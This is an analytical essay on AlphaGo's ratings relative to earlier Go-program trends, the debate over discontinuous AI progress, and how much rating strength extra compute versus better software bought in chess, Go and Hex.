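| AlphaGo Master | Beat Ke Jie 3–0, May 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, announced October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Like AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself. DeepMind's paper and *truth from zero* (2017) both give its rating as 5,185, so the 5,135 given by Thompson and colleagues is probably a slip. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games in 100 against AlphaGo Master, which fits the higher rating slightly better, since about 87 wins would be expected at 5,185 and about 83 at 5,135. The World Economic Forum (2017) also mentions a rating of just over 4,000, which belongs to a version that had trained for only three days.

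The World Economic Forum gives Ke Jie, the best human player, a rating of about 3,700, almost 1,500 points below AlphaGo Zero's. The comparable gap in chess at the time was about 600 points. The estimate for Go is probably too high, because the only opponents near Zero's level were other versions of AlphaGo. Chess ratings tend to exaggerate gains when a program plays its own earlier versions, and nothing suggests that Go is different. AlphaGo Lee's rating is more reliable, because that version played five serious games against one of the world's best players.

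### How many years early

In the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran among programs, Crazy Stone was the highest-rated older program, at 1,929. AlphaGo Fan was rated 1,215 points higher. How many years of progress that lead represents depends on which earlier rate is used. Thompson and colleagues found an average gain of 84 points a year since the 1970s, while Zen gained one dan a year on KGS, or 230 points a year by DeepMind's conversion.

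These two rates are closer than they look. Thompson and colleagues worked out each program's rank from its opponents and handicaps, then converted ranks to Elo using the European scale. If a rank is worth 114 points on that scale, 84 points a year is about three quarters of a rank a year. At 230 points per rank, the same progress is about 170 points a year. The table shows how far each version of AlphaGo was ahead of Crazy Stone's trend, after subtracting the time since October 2015.

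| Version | Years early at 84 points a year | Years early at 170 points a year | Years early at 230 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 21 | 10 | 7 |
| AlphaGo Master | 33 | 16 | 11 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 37 | 17 | 12 |

The 84-point column divides DeepMind's points by a slope in European points, which mixes two units and roughly doubles the answer. In the other columns, which give better estimates, AlphaGo Fan falls short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, AlphaGo Lee is at or below that threshold, and the two later versions are above it. The long-run average has another flaw as a baseline because it includes AlphaGo's own results, which make the earlier trend look steeper than it was.

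The slowdown before AlphaGo affects the estimate of how early it was even more. The best programs went from 5 dan in 2011 to 6 dan in 2015, a gain of about 58 points a year, and at that rate AlphaGo Fan was 21 years early. Extending the earlier pace of one dan a year from 2011 would put the best programs at the equivalent of 9 dan by 2015, three ranks above their actual level. Measured against that trend, AlphaGo Fan was a little over two years early, because most of its lead made up the shortfall.

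Handicaps against professionals give a similar result. Zen needed four stones against Takemiya in March 2012. If programs gained one stone a year, they would have been ready to play him even in March 2016, the month Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo. Takemiya was in his sixties and weaker than the champions of the time, so the trend would probably have reached their level about a year later. Still, measured in stones, AlphaGo Lee was close to the trend of 2008 to 2012.

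Brundage reports that Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extended the trend as of 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too soon. An update in 2014 would probably have given a later date because progress had slowed, though Brundage doubts that the new date would have been as much as ten years away.

Many experts had expected Go to take longer. Silver and colleagues write that people had thought a victory over a professional was at least a decade away, and Coulom had said much the same to *Wired*. Brundage found no careful survey behind such statements, and some specialists were more optimistic. Michael Bowling, who had led work on a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. The surprise in early 2016 is therefore better evidence about how experts forecast than about whether progress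 in Go departed from its trend.

Ratings from games among programs also seem to exaggerate the gap between programs and top professionals. Crazy Stone was about 1,770 points below Ke Jie on DeepMind's scale, or nearly eight stones at 230 points per stone. Yet in 2015 the best programs needed only three or four handicap stones against 9-dan professionals. Older opponents, longer thinking times and a higher Elo value per stone among top players could all contribute to the difference. AlphaGo therefore looks further ahead of the trend when the gap is measured in Elo than when it is measured in stones.

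### The argument over smooth inputs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could advance abruptly, cites AlphaGo to argue that gradual technical progress doesn't guarantee gradual gains in ability. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology yet broke the trend in Go. It had technical forerunners, he says, but "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability." A system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs may have far less than 95% of the final system's ability.

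Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects more gradual progress, and others reply that investment in Go also jumped with AlphaGo. DeepMind spent more money, employed more people and used more computing power than earlier Go projects, so one should expect a break in the rating curve even if ability responds smoothly to investment.

Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaGo contained little new technology is mostly right. Monte Carlo tree search was nine years old, and other researchers had already trained networks to predict expert moves. The most important new part was the value network, together with a way to use it in the search. Silver and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing it. The complete program, running on a single machine with eight GPUs, was rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without the playouts and 2,077 without the policy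 network. Each part therefore added 474 to 813 points once the other two were in place, equal to two to three and a half years of progress at Zen's pace.

Those losses support the point about the twentieth insight. They also show that there was room for intermediate programs, since every version with one part missing was still rated above Crazy Stone. If separate teams had published these versions a year apart, the graph would show a steep climb in several steps. Instead, it shows one jump, because DeepMind developed the whole system privately and published the finished program. One question on Issawiki is how good DeepMind's second-best attempt was. The stripped-down versions are the closest thing to an answer, although they were made for a test and were not earlier designs.

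Brundage makes the most detailed case that hardware mattered. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with different numbers of GPUs and found that its strength ranged from amateur to professional level.

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

With one GPU, AlphaGo was only about 250 points above Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 CPUs and no GPU. Brundage suspects that the newest version of Zen may have been as strong. On this reading, most of the gap between AlphaGo and its rivals came from DeepMind's large cluster, and AlphaGo would have been only modestly stronger on equal hardware.

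The rest of the table makes that reading hard to accept. A second GPU added 557 points, far more than any later increase, which suggests that one GPU could not keep up with the search's 40 parallel threads. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already 809 points above Crazy Stone, about two thirds of AlphaGo Fan's lead. Expanding the hardware to 176 GPUs and 1,202 CPUs added about 400 more. The comparison is rough, because the hardware test allowed two seconds per move and the tournament with Crazy Stone allowed five. AlphaGo's machine also had 48 CPUs to Crazy Stone's 32, and Silver and colleagues tested no version with fewer, but it was still a single machine rather than a cluster.

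The day before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage extended the hardware curve to five minutes of thinking per move and got a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. The projection assumed constant returns to hardware. Returns had already dropped at the top of the range, where going from 176 to 280 GPUs added only 28 points, so longer thinking time alone probably would not have been enough to reach Lee's level. AlphaGo Lee also had better networks than the version that beat Fan Hui.

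The hardware AlphaGo played on explains even less of its later improvement. AlphaGo Master was rated more than 1,100 points higher than AlphaGo Lee, though it used 4 TPUs instead of 48. Silver and Hassabis credit changes to the algorithm for most of the increase in power and efficiency.

Zen's progress after DeepMind published its methods supports the same conclusion. In the second half of 2016, running on two CPUs and four GPUs, Zen played Cho Chikun without a handicap and lost by only two games to one. In March 2015, Cho had beaten Crazy Stone after giving it a three-stone handicap. The Japanese company Dwango was sponsoring Zen by 2016, so it was no longer a hobby project, but its hardware was still far smaller than the cluster AlphaGo had used to beat Fan Hui.

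AlphaGo differed more clearly from earlier Go programs in the size of its team. Grace found that individuals or pairs wrote most of the leading programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone, and that university groups wrote most of the others. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20, by Brundage's estimate, and some of them were experts in computer Go. Brundage compares the effort to Deep Blue and argues that forecasters should have adjusted the old trend for a project of this size. But there was no reliable way to do this, because no earlier Go team had been nearly as large. AlphaGo's larger team also makes it weak evidence that a small team could produce a similar leap. A single large project isn't enough to establish how ratings normally respond to team size.

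Training compute may be the input that rose most sharply. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the compute used to train more than 100 notable AI systems. From 2010 the typical amount doubled about every six months. In late 2015, AlphaGo began a separate trend of very large systems, which used about a hundred times as much compute as those on the older trend. Sevilla and colleagues say they chose the systems in this group partly by intuition and that other readings of the data are possible.

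AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used a lot of compute even for that group, and a trend through the record-setting systems fits much better without them. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took only about 1.5 times as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest systems doubled every ten months, a rate that would have produced an increase of eight or nine times.

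The best evidence for Christiano's side is that the two versions with ratings furthest above the old Go trend also used far more training compute than the trend at the time. AlphaGo Fan is harder for that side to explain because it needed much less training, about a month in total on 50 GPUs. It was still about five stones stronger than Crazy Stone, and AlphaGo kept about two thirds of that lead on a single machine with 48 CPUs and two GPUs. A forecaster who knew DeepMind's budget might have expected a break in the curve, but the public ratings showed little sign of one until the last few months, when other programmers had started to use the same kind of network.

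## How much strength extra computing buys

There are two ways to estimate how many rating points extra computing adds. One is to give a program twice as long to think and measure how much better it plays. The other is to compare programs from several decades and see how ratings rose as computers got faster. Only the first method isolates the effect of computing, because the second also counts improvements that programmers made to the software. People quote both kinds of estimate as points per doubling of computing, and the figures range from 14 to more than 300.

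### One program with more time

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, ran the first careful tests with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. (He is not the Neil Thompson who led the 2022 study of computing power.) He had Belle play copies of itself that searched one ply less deeply. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that the first experiment covered depths of three to eight plies and found an average gain of 246 points per ply. A second, in 1983, went up to nine plies and found 217. Grace, relying on a 1991 book by David Levy and Monty Newborn, gives about 200 points per ply for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000. Above 2,000, roughly the level of the best programs in 1980, each ply added less.

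Levy and Newborn estimated that a computer has to be six times faster to search one ply deeper. A sixfold speedup is about 2.6 doublings, so 200 points per ply is about 77 points per doubling. Converted the same way, Belle's two averages are 95 and 84 points per doubling.

These matches had only 20 games each. Heinz gives the standard error of a score w over n games as √(w(1 − w)/n). If the deeper version scores 15 points out of 20, the 95% range for its true expected score is 0.56 to 0.94, which corresponds to a rating gap of 40 to 480 points. Other teams repeated the test in the 1990s with the programs Hitech, Lotech, Phoenix and The Turk, in matches of 16 to 80 games, and reported gains of 195 to 232 points per ply. The averages agree fairly well, but the matches had too few games to show whether the ninth ply was worth less than the fifth. Heinz estimates that this would take at least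 about 1,000 games per match.

Heinz then played 17,150 games between versions of the commercial program Fritz 6, one searching a ply deeper than the other, at depths of 5 to 12 plies. As both versions searched more deeply, the one with the extra ply won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same. There were enough games to show diminishing returns with 95% confidence. Haworth recalculated the statistics in *Self-Play* and found somewhat stronger evidence for diminishing returns than Heinz had.

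In an earlier experiment, in 1997, Robert Hyatt and Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. At each ply from the ninth on, Crafty switched to a new best move in 15% to 17% of positions, with hardly any decline. The gain from each extra ply could still have shrunk, although the result seemed to suggest otherwise, if the new moves were only slightly better than the old ones.

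Modern programs allow much longer tests. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) started with Stockfish 8 searching about 17.5 million nodes per move, which corresponds to its CCRL rating of 3,302. He played it against a copy with half the time, and kept halving the time in this way, twelve times in all. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points, and the last, from about 8,500 nodes to 4,300, lowered it by 335. Hippke also plotted an earlier test of the same kind with Houdini 3, a program from around 2013. The table gives the average gain per doubling in each part of the range.

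| Nodes per move | Stockfish 8 | Houdini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 65,000 | 225 | 226 |
| 65,000 to 1 million | 101 | 135 |
| 1 million to 4 million | 32 | 86 |
| 4 million to 17 million | 17 | not tested |

The averages are more reliable than the individual steps. Hippke's early matches had only 100 games, too few to distinguish a 14-point gap from zero, and the Stockfish results vary erratically even where he played 1,000. Different programs also do different amounts of work per node, so the near-perfect agreement in the first row is partly luck. But the decline in both columns is far too large to be noise.

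Most of the steep part of the curve lies at node counts far below what a modern computer can search. By Hippke's figures, a good home processor of 1989 would have run Stockfish 8 at about 1,000 nodes per second, or 180,000 nodes in a three-minute move. A fast desktop processor of 2021 ran it at 71 million nodes per second and would cover the whole tested range in a quarter of a second.

Programs that use neural networks show the same pattern. For *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style chess program and played it against Stockfish 13 at fixed node counts. Increasing from 100 to 1,000 searches per move added 469 points, increasing to 10,000 added another 189, and increasing to 100,000 added another 137. Part of the decline in gains may come from the larger searches examining several branches at once, which can make them slightly less efficient.

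Braun's ratings depend on a published calibration of Stockfish 13, which rates the program at several node counts. Its rating is 2,220 with 5,000 nodes per move, 2,960 with 50,000 and 3,230 with 200,000. Each doubling adds an average of 223 points between 5,000 and 50,000 nodes and 135 points between 50,000 and 200,000, close to the older programs' gains at similar node counts.

In Go, Grace found two tests from the years after Monte Carlo tree search arrived. A 2008 project compared MoGo, then among the best programs, with the much weaker FatMan. The testers started MoGo at 64 playouts per move and FatMan at 1,024 to make them about equally strong, then kept doubling both. Each doubling added about 100 points, with smaller gains at higher playout counts. Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly found similar gains for their program Pachi in 2011, although they tested it against a different Go program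 rather than itself. In the middle of the range, a Go program had about a 65% chance of beating a copy with half the computing.

### Sixty years of programs on one line

Levy and Newborn tried to support Belle's figure of 200 rating points per ply with historical data. They found that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 points for each additional ply that faster hardware allowed. Grace objects that this would leave almost no room for gains from better software in those 11 years, which is hard to believe. Most of the programs were also already rated above 2,000, where Belle had gained less per ply. The two figures probably agreed by coincidence.

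Thompson and colleagues made the historical comparison on a larger scale. They treated computing as an input to production, like labor or machinery, and asked how output varied with it. For chess, they had 31 observations from 1957 to 2019 and measured computing by the number of positions a program examined. For Go, they had 104 observations, starting in 1990 because earlier records seldom include the hardware, and measured computing in arithmetic operations per second. They then fitted a straight line relating ratings to the logarithm of computing.

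A tenfold increase in computing was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 more in Go, or 73 and 74 points per doubling. The standard errors of the tenfold figures are 16 and 24 points, which gives 95% ranges of roughly 210 to 275 for chess and 200 to 295 for Go. Individual Go programs were typically about 400 points from the trend line, compared with 180 for chess programs.

The similarity between the chess and Go slopes depends on the European conversion from Go ranks to Elo, which makes it less remarkable. With DeepMind's conversion, the Go slope would be roughly twice as steep.

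Thompson and colleagues describe computing as the cause of these gains. They base this on experiments in which engineers in each field showed directly that more computing improves results, so they don't need the regression to prove it. The tests on Belle, Fritz and Stockfish support them on that point, but the regression's slope can still be wrong about how much computing helps.

The chess and Go regressions have computing as their only input, so they can't separate its effect from that of software, which improved over the same years. (For oil drilling, another of their cases, Thompson and colleagues removed the trend over time first.) Suppose a tenfold increase in computing adds only 100 points, while better software adds 20 points a year. Chess programs' computing grew by about 38% a year, or 1.4 factors of ten over ten years. Ratings would then rise by 140 points from computing and 200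 from software, or 340 in total. Dividing by 1.4 gives a regression slope of 243 points per tenfold increase in computing. If a tenfold increase instead adds 200 points and software only 6 a year, the total is again 340 and the slope is again 243.

### The slope as a power law

The chess slope can also be written in terms of Bradley–Terry strength, γ. If a is the rating at one unit of computing and C is the amount of computing, then

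R = a + 242 log₁₀ C

γ = 10^(R/400) = 10^(a/400) × C^(242/400)

The first factor is a constant, so strength grows as computing to the power 242/400, or about 0.6. Ten times the computing gives four times the strength and an expected score of 80% against the slower program. Twice the computing gives 1.5 times the strength and a score of 60%. Doubling the strength takes about three times the computing.

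Thompson and colleagues find that steady improvement takes exponential growth in computing, and they contrast this with standard economic theory, which usually assumes a power law. For chess, though, the contrast comes entirely from measuring output in Elo. If output is measured as strength instead, the same line is a power law with an exponent below 1, the ordinary case of diminishing returns in economics. Neither measure is more correct, but "exponentially more computing for linear gains" sounds much worse than "ten times the computing for four times the strength."

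The same gain can look negligible when measured as a score against a fixed opponent. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a win rate cannot exceed 100%, even though strength may have no upper limit. At the historical slope, ten times as much computing would raise a score of 99% only to 99.75%.

### How bending curves make a straight line

Every well-measured program gains less from each successive doubling, yet the line through six decades of programs is fairly straight. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Program A gains 80 points from its first doubling of computer speed, then 60, 40, 20 and 10. Program B comes out when computers are four times as fast as at the start, and program C when they are 16 times as fast. Their gains shrink in the same pattern as A's.

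| Computer speed | Program A | Program B | Program C | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | | | 2,000 |
| 2 | 2,080 | | | 2,080 |
| 4 | 2,140 | 2,160 | | 2,160 |
| 8 | 2,180 | 2,240 | | 2,240 |
| 16 | 2,200 | 2,300 | 2,320 | 2,320 |
| 32 | 2,210 | 2,340 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

The top rating rises by exactly 80 points with every doubling of computing power, although no single program gains that much more than once. Over five doublings, the top rating rises by 400 points, whereas Program A, unchanged and running on the same computers, would have gained 210. A new program needs only a small lead when it appears, 20 points here, because its lead grows as computers speed up and the older program levels off.

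Chess programmers have reasons to design for the computers they own. Hippke explains that developers test most changes in very fast games, because they need thousands of games per change, while the main competitions reward strength at longer time limits. Programmers don't tune for computers a hundred times slower than those in use, and they can't easily tune for computers a hundred times faster.

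Jones found the same pattern in a controlled experiment. He trained about 200 AlphaZero networks of different sizes to play Hex on boards three to nine cells wide, saved about 2,800 copies during training, and had the copies play each other. As training went on, each network's rating rose in an S-shaped curve from the level of random play and leveled off. But the best rating at each amount of training compute, whichever network achieved it, rose in a straight line until near perfect play. Small networks led at first, and larger ones overtook them as they leveled off. The historical chess line is weaker evidence about the effect of computing, because new chess programs also brought new ideas, while the successive Hex networks were only bigger versions of the same design.

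### Compute spent on training

On the sloping part of Jones's line, ten times the training compute added 500 points, or about 150 per doubling. Jones says this means an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of the time. He notes that the same result would come from a very simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. He suggests that learning Hex may amount to collecting strategies in proportion to compute and picking the best.

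Jones's Hex results fit the random-number game less closely than this suggests. In the game, strength is exactly proportional to compute, which gives 400 points per tenfold increase. In Hex, doubling the training compute more than doubled strength. Jones's slope of 500 points implies an exponent of 1.25 and a 70% win rate for an agent with twice its opponent's compute, and Neumann and Gros put the exponent for his data at about 1.3. The slope rose to 600 when Jones checked his ratings by playing every agent against a single strong opponent.

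Neumann and Gros found much smaller gains in two other games. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. In both games, strength grew as training compute to the power 0.55, a gain of 220 rating points for each tenfold increase in compute, or 66 for each doubling. They don't know why the gains were so much larger in Hex. The reason may be the game itself, or that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider.

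These returns require enlarging the network along with the training, because a network of fixed size gains less and less from more training. With ample training, strength in Connect Four grew as network size to the power 0.88. Setting this equal to the power law for compute, which has an exponent of 0.55, gives the best network size for a given amount of compute. That size grows as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.63, so ten times the compute needs a network about four times as large.

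This is roughly what happened to Braun in 2026. His final network had 6.3 million parameters and reached a rating of 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, after two and a half days of training on eight graphics processors rented for $43.20. More training then did almost nothing. Across 28 evaluations over 9.2 hours, the second half averaged only 3 points higher than the first. Braun thinks further training might add tens of points but not hundreds, and he lists a larger network first among the changes to try. He did try one for a limited time, and it only caught up with the smaller network.

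Larger networks don't always play better, even with plenty of training. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on checkers and Oware, a traditional African board game. Ratings rose with network size and then fell. Agents trained with other settings scored higher at Oware, so the original Oware agents had not reached perfect play. Neumann and Gros suspect the cause is how often different positions come up. Games of Oware and checkers converge on a fairly small set of endings, so the same late positions appear often in training. The largest networks got better at those and worse at the early positions that mattered more.

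Developers can also make a program stronger by giving it more compute while it plays. Jones found that a program trained with ten times more compute could play equally well with 15 times less search, so multiplying training compute helped slightly more than multiplying search compute by the same factor. He had expected search to need far less compute than training, because search has to solve only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

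Whether compute is better spent on training or on search during play depends on how much the program will play. If the trade-off found in Hex held everywhere, the total compute needed for a given strength would be lowest when training used about 1.2 times as much as all later play combined. A program should then rely more on training and less on search if it is built for millions of games rather than one match.

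A chess experiment suggests that extra search can make up for a smaller network only up to a point. Braun trained a second network, 13 times smaller than the first, to imitate it. The small network reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the full network reached 2,925 with 1,000. The small network was slightly weaker even though it used roughly seven times as much arithmetic per move.

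### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the main results to points per doubling.

| Test or record | What increased | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Belle, ratings of 1,400 to 2,000 | Search depth, at six times the speed per ply | 77 |
| Belle, averages of the two experiments | Search depth, at six times the speed per ply | 84 to 95 |
| Zugzwang, 1994 | Search speed | 109 |
| TechMate, 1988 | Thinking time | 156 |
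| Houdini 3 | Nodes per move | 303 falling to 79 |
| Stockfish 8 | Nodes per move | 335 falling to 14 |
| Braun's chess network | Searches per move | 141 falling to 41 |
| MoGo, FatMan and Pachi in Go | Playouts per move | About 100, falling |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | Computing across programs | 73 |
| Go programs since 1990 | Computing across programs | 74 |
| Hex | Training compute | 150 |
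| Connect Four and Pentago | Training compute | 66 |

The gain from a doubling depends most on the number of nodes it starts from, since Stockfish 8 accounts for both the highest and the lowest figures in the table. Belle gained less per doubling than Stockfish did at a few thousand nodes, but the estimate for Belle also depends on Levy and Newborn's factor of six in computing per extra ply. With a factor of four, 200 points per ply would be 100 points per doubling.

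The measured gain also depends on the opponent. Belle, Zugzwang, TechMate and Stockfish 8 played copies of themselves. Self-play exaggerates the gains from new versions of Stockfish and may well do the same for extra computing. Braun's network and Pachi played other programs, so their figures are probably closer to the gain from extra computing in a tournament.

The historical slopes combine the gain from computing with the gain from software improvements over the same period. They are therefore not an average of the slopes for single programs, although their 73 and 74 points fall well within that range. The gain from computing alone could be as small as Stockfish 8's at high node counts or as large as Belle's.

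### A limit or a logarithm?

In an oral history recorded in 2005, Ken Thompson recalled that Belle gained about 100 points per doubling in the early 1980s. He called the curve "asymptotic," though he added that you couldn't really tell where it rolled over. A commenter on Hippke's post suspects that Thompson, like other practitioners, mistook a logarithmic curve for one that was flattening out. A logarithmic curve never stops rising, but it seems to level off when computing is plotted on an ordinary axis, because each doubling takes up twice as much room as the last. Someone who thinks the curve has reached a limit may give up on faster hardware too early.

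The danger is real, but the objection doesn't apply to what Thompson measured. He counted rating points per ply, and each extra ply multiplies the computing by about the same factor, so a logarithmic curve would have given him the same number of points for every ply. A falling number is evidence of a curve flatter than a logarithmic one. However, Thompson's matches of 20 games were too short to establish a decline or rule one out.

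The later tests show diminishing returns for the programs they cover. Houdini 3 gained 303 points from the first doubling and less from each one after it, down to 79 from the eleventh. Heinz found a decline in Fritz 6 using far more games than Thompson had. Jones's Hex networks also leveled off when he gave them more search during play. This leveling off was regular enough to forecast in at least one case. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve made of several smoothly joined power laws to part of the data for one of Jones's networks, and the curve correctly predicted the rest.

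It is harder to say whether a single program's curve has a ceiling. Each doubling gave Houdini about 13% less than the one before. If that pattern continued forever, all further doublings together would add only about 550 points. But a slower decline would fit the last few doublings nearly as well, and with some slower declines the rating would rise without limit.

The commenter is more convincing in arguing that a program's leveling off is a poor reason to stop buying faster computers, because the next program may use them better. Ken Thompson doesn't seem to have concluded that faster computers weren't worth buying. His rough calculations in the early 1980s suggested that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. The Deep Blue team, planning the hardware to beat Kasparov, assumed that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points, or 60 per doubling.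 That was well below Belle's average but still enough to justify building the machine.

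## How much of the gain came from better software

Faster computers account for only part of the rise in ratings, and the main estimates disagree on how much. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in strength among chess programs and 49% among Go programs. Grace attributes about half of the progress in both games to hardware. In experiments that run old and new programs on the same computer, software usually accounts for the larger share of the gain.

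Grace's figure is the roughest of these. It compares an estimate of what faster hardware should have added with the total gain, and Grace calls the chess estimates "very noisy." Grace cites chess programmers' folklore that doubling processor speed adds 60 rating points. The computing that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, or a little under half a doubling, so hardware would have added about 28 points a year, just over half of the 50 points a year that programs gained. But tests on single programs have produced values across the whole range from 30 to 90 points per doubling, and hardware's share would be 28% at the low end and 84% at the high end.

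### What the 88% measures

Thompson and colleagues' fitted line accounts for 88% of the variance in the 31 chess programs' ratings. They treat the other 12% as the part that computing doesn't explain, such as algorithmic improvements independent of computing power. But the 88% only measures how closely the ratings follow the line. Like the line's slope, it includes the gains from software that improved while computers got faster.

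Another result in the same study shows how serious this is. When Thompson and colleagues fit the growth of computing against the calendar year, the year explains 88% of the variation in computing for chess and 74% for Go. Suppose that faster computers had added nothing, and that better software had raised ratings by the same number of points every year. Ratings would then follow the calendar perfectly. The share explained in a regression with one input is the square of the correlation, which is the same in both directions, so computing would still "explain" 88% of the variation in chess ratings. The published figure is also 88%, though the exact match is partly luck because the two regressions cover slightly different sets of programs. In Go, the same imaginary history would give 74%, well above the 49% that Thompson and colleagues found.

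Adding software to the regression as a second input would not help much. Nobody has a yearly measure of software quality, so the obvious substitute is the calendar year. If computing had grown at exactly the same rate every year, no amount of data could then separate the two inputs. Because it did not, the regression could separate them, but only by using programs that had unusually much or little computing for their time. In chess, those departures make up 12% of the variation in computing, so the margin of error on computing's effect would nearly triple, other things being equal. The most extreme departures are also bad test cases. Deep Blue, for example, had far more computing power than its rivals, but a specialist team had also worked on it for years.

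The shares also depend on how ratings are scaled. When Thompson and colleagues use the logarithm of the rating, computing explains 80% of the variation in chess and 63% in Go.

One standard remedy for shared trends is to compare changes instead of levels. In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues test whether programs that used much more computing than their predecessors also gained more points. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing goes with 209 extra points, not far below the original 246, but changes in computing explain only 24% of the variation in gains. In chess, the gain drops from 242 points to 93, with a 95% range from about −15 to 200, and computing explains 3%. The chess result deserves little weight. Its typical error is 1,766 points, more than half the distance between a beginner and the best program ever, and, oddly, it uses 82 observations while the main regression has 31. Thompson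 and colleagues also point out that the test is harsh because it gives programmers no time to adapt their software to a new computer.

Besides the engineers' experiments, Thompson and colleagues cite spending as evidence that their results are causal. Across the five fields they studied, organizations paid hundreds of millions of dollars for bigger computers, which would be hard to explain if the computers made no difference. Thompson and colleagues accept that chess since 1997 may be an exception, since the cost of the hardware peaked around Deep Blue's matches and then fell. The spending is good evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from computing, because a faster computer can be worth buying even if most of the progress comes from software.

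Their conclusion is more qualified than the percentages. It attributes half or more of the improvement to computing power and, implicitly, to "the algorithm changes needed to harness it." It therefore credits computing with much of what other people call software progress.

### Old programs against new ones

A more direct method is to run a new program on an old computer, or an old program on a new one. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, used the first approach with Stockfish 8. Hardware overhang means that computers are already fast enough for some level of performance but the software is not yet good enough to reach it, so better software can bring a jump in ability without new hardware.

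Hippke played a slowed-down Stockfish 8 in thousands of games against older programs and faster copies of itself, then converted the results to processor speeds. The program fell to Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486 processor, introduced in 1994, runs 70 million. An ordinary home computer with 2016 software could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did.

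Instructions per second are only a rough guide to how fast a chess program runs, so Hippke repeated the exercise a year later using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer in 1997. Programs of the day reached that level on home computers only around 2006, so the overhang was about ten years. Hippke considers this estimate more realistic than the first.

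His own figures point to an earlier date, though. He lists a 75 MHz Pentium of 1995 at 6,200 nodes per second, or 1.1 million nodes in a three-minute tournament move. With about that many nodes, Stockfish 8 is rated 3,205 in his table. Even on his 1989 processor, with 180,000 nodes per move, it would reach about 3,000. These are CCRL ratings, not human ones, and a computer of 1989 had far less than the gigabyte of memory that Hippke gave the program in the original test. Still, 1997 is more likely to be too late than too early. Deep Blue examined about 32,000 times as many positions per second as the 1995 Pentium.

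*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* covers a shorter period. Hippke played Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021, in games of 30 seconds or less, and varied how much time each side had. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much time to match Stockfish 13. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing an old program needs to match a new one. Over the same eight years, good processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish.

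Hardware increased effective computing by a factor of eight, which is three doublings, and software increased it by a factor of 32, which is five more, for a total of eight. Software doubled effective computing about every 19 months, and hardware every 32 months.

Hippke also calculated hardware's share in rating points, but the calculation is flawed. Running Stockfish 3 on the eight times faster computer raised its rating by 189 points. He compared this with the gap between the two versions, which is 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, and concluded that computing explains 30% to 50% of the progress. But both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they include no gain from faster hardware. CCRL's reference processor, the i7-4770K, is the one Hippke chose to represent 2013, so the 379 points are what the new software adds on the old computer.

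The total gain also includes what the new computer adds to Stockfish 13. Hippke did not measure that amount, so the table uses three assumed values. The middle one is based on about 17 points per doubling, the average for Stockfish 8 at high node counts, and the last is equal to the gain for Stockfish 3.

| Points the new computer adds to Stockfish 13 | Total gain | Hardware's share, upgrading the computer first | Hardware's share, upgrading the software first |
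|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 379 | 50% | 0% |
| 50 | 429 | 44% | 12% |
| 189 | 568 | 33% | 33% |

The order matters because the old program gains more from a faster computer than the new one does. Upgrading the computer first adds 189 points, while upgrading it after the software may add only 50. Neither order is the correct one. On these figures, Hippke's 50% is the most that hardware could have contributed, and only if Stockfish 13 gained nothing from the new computer.

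The figures aren't fully consistent. The 189 points came from three doublings, or 63 points each, so the five doublings that let Stockfish 3 draw level should be worth about 315 points, not 379. Using the lower number would raise hardware's share by up to ten percentage points, but software would still account for about half of the gain or more in most cases.

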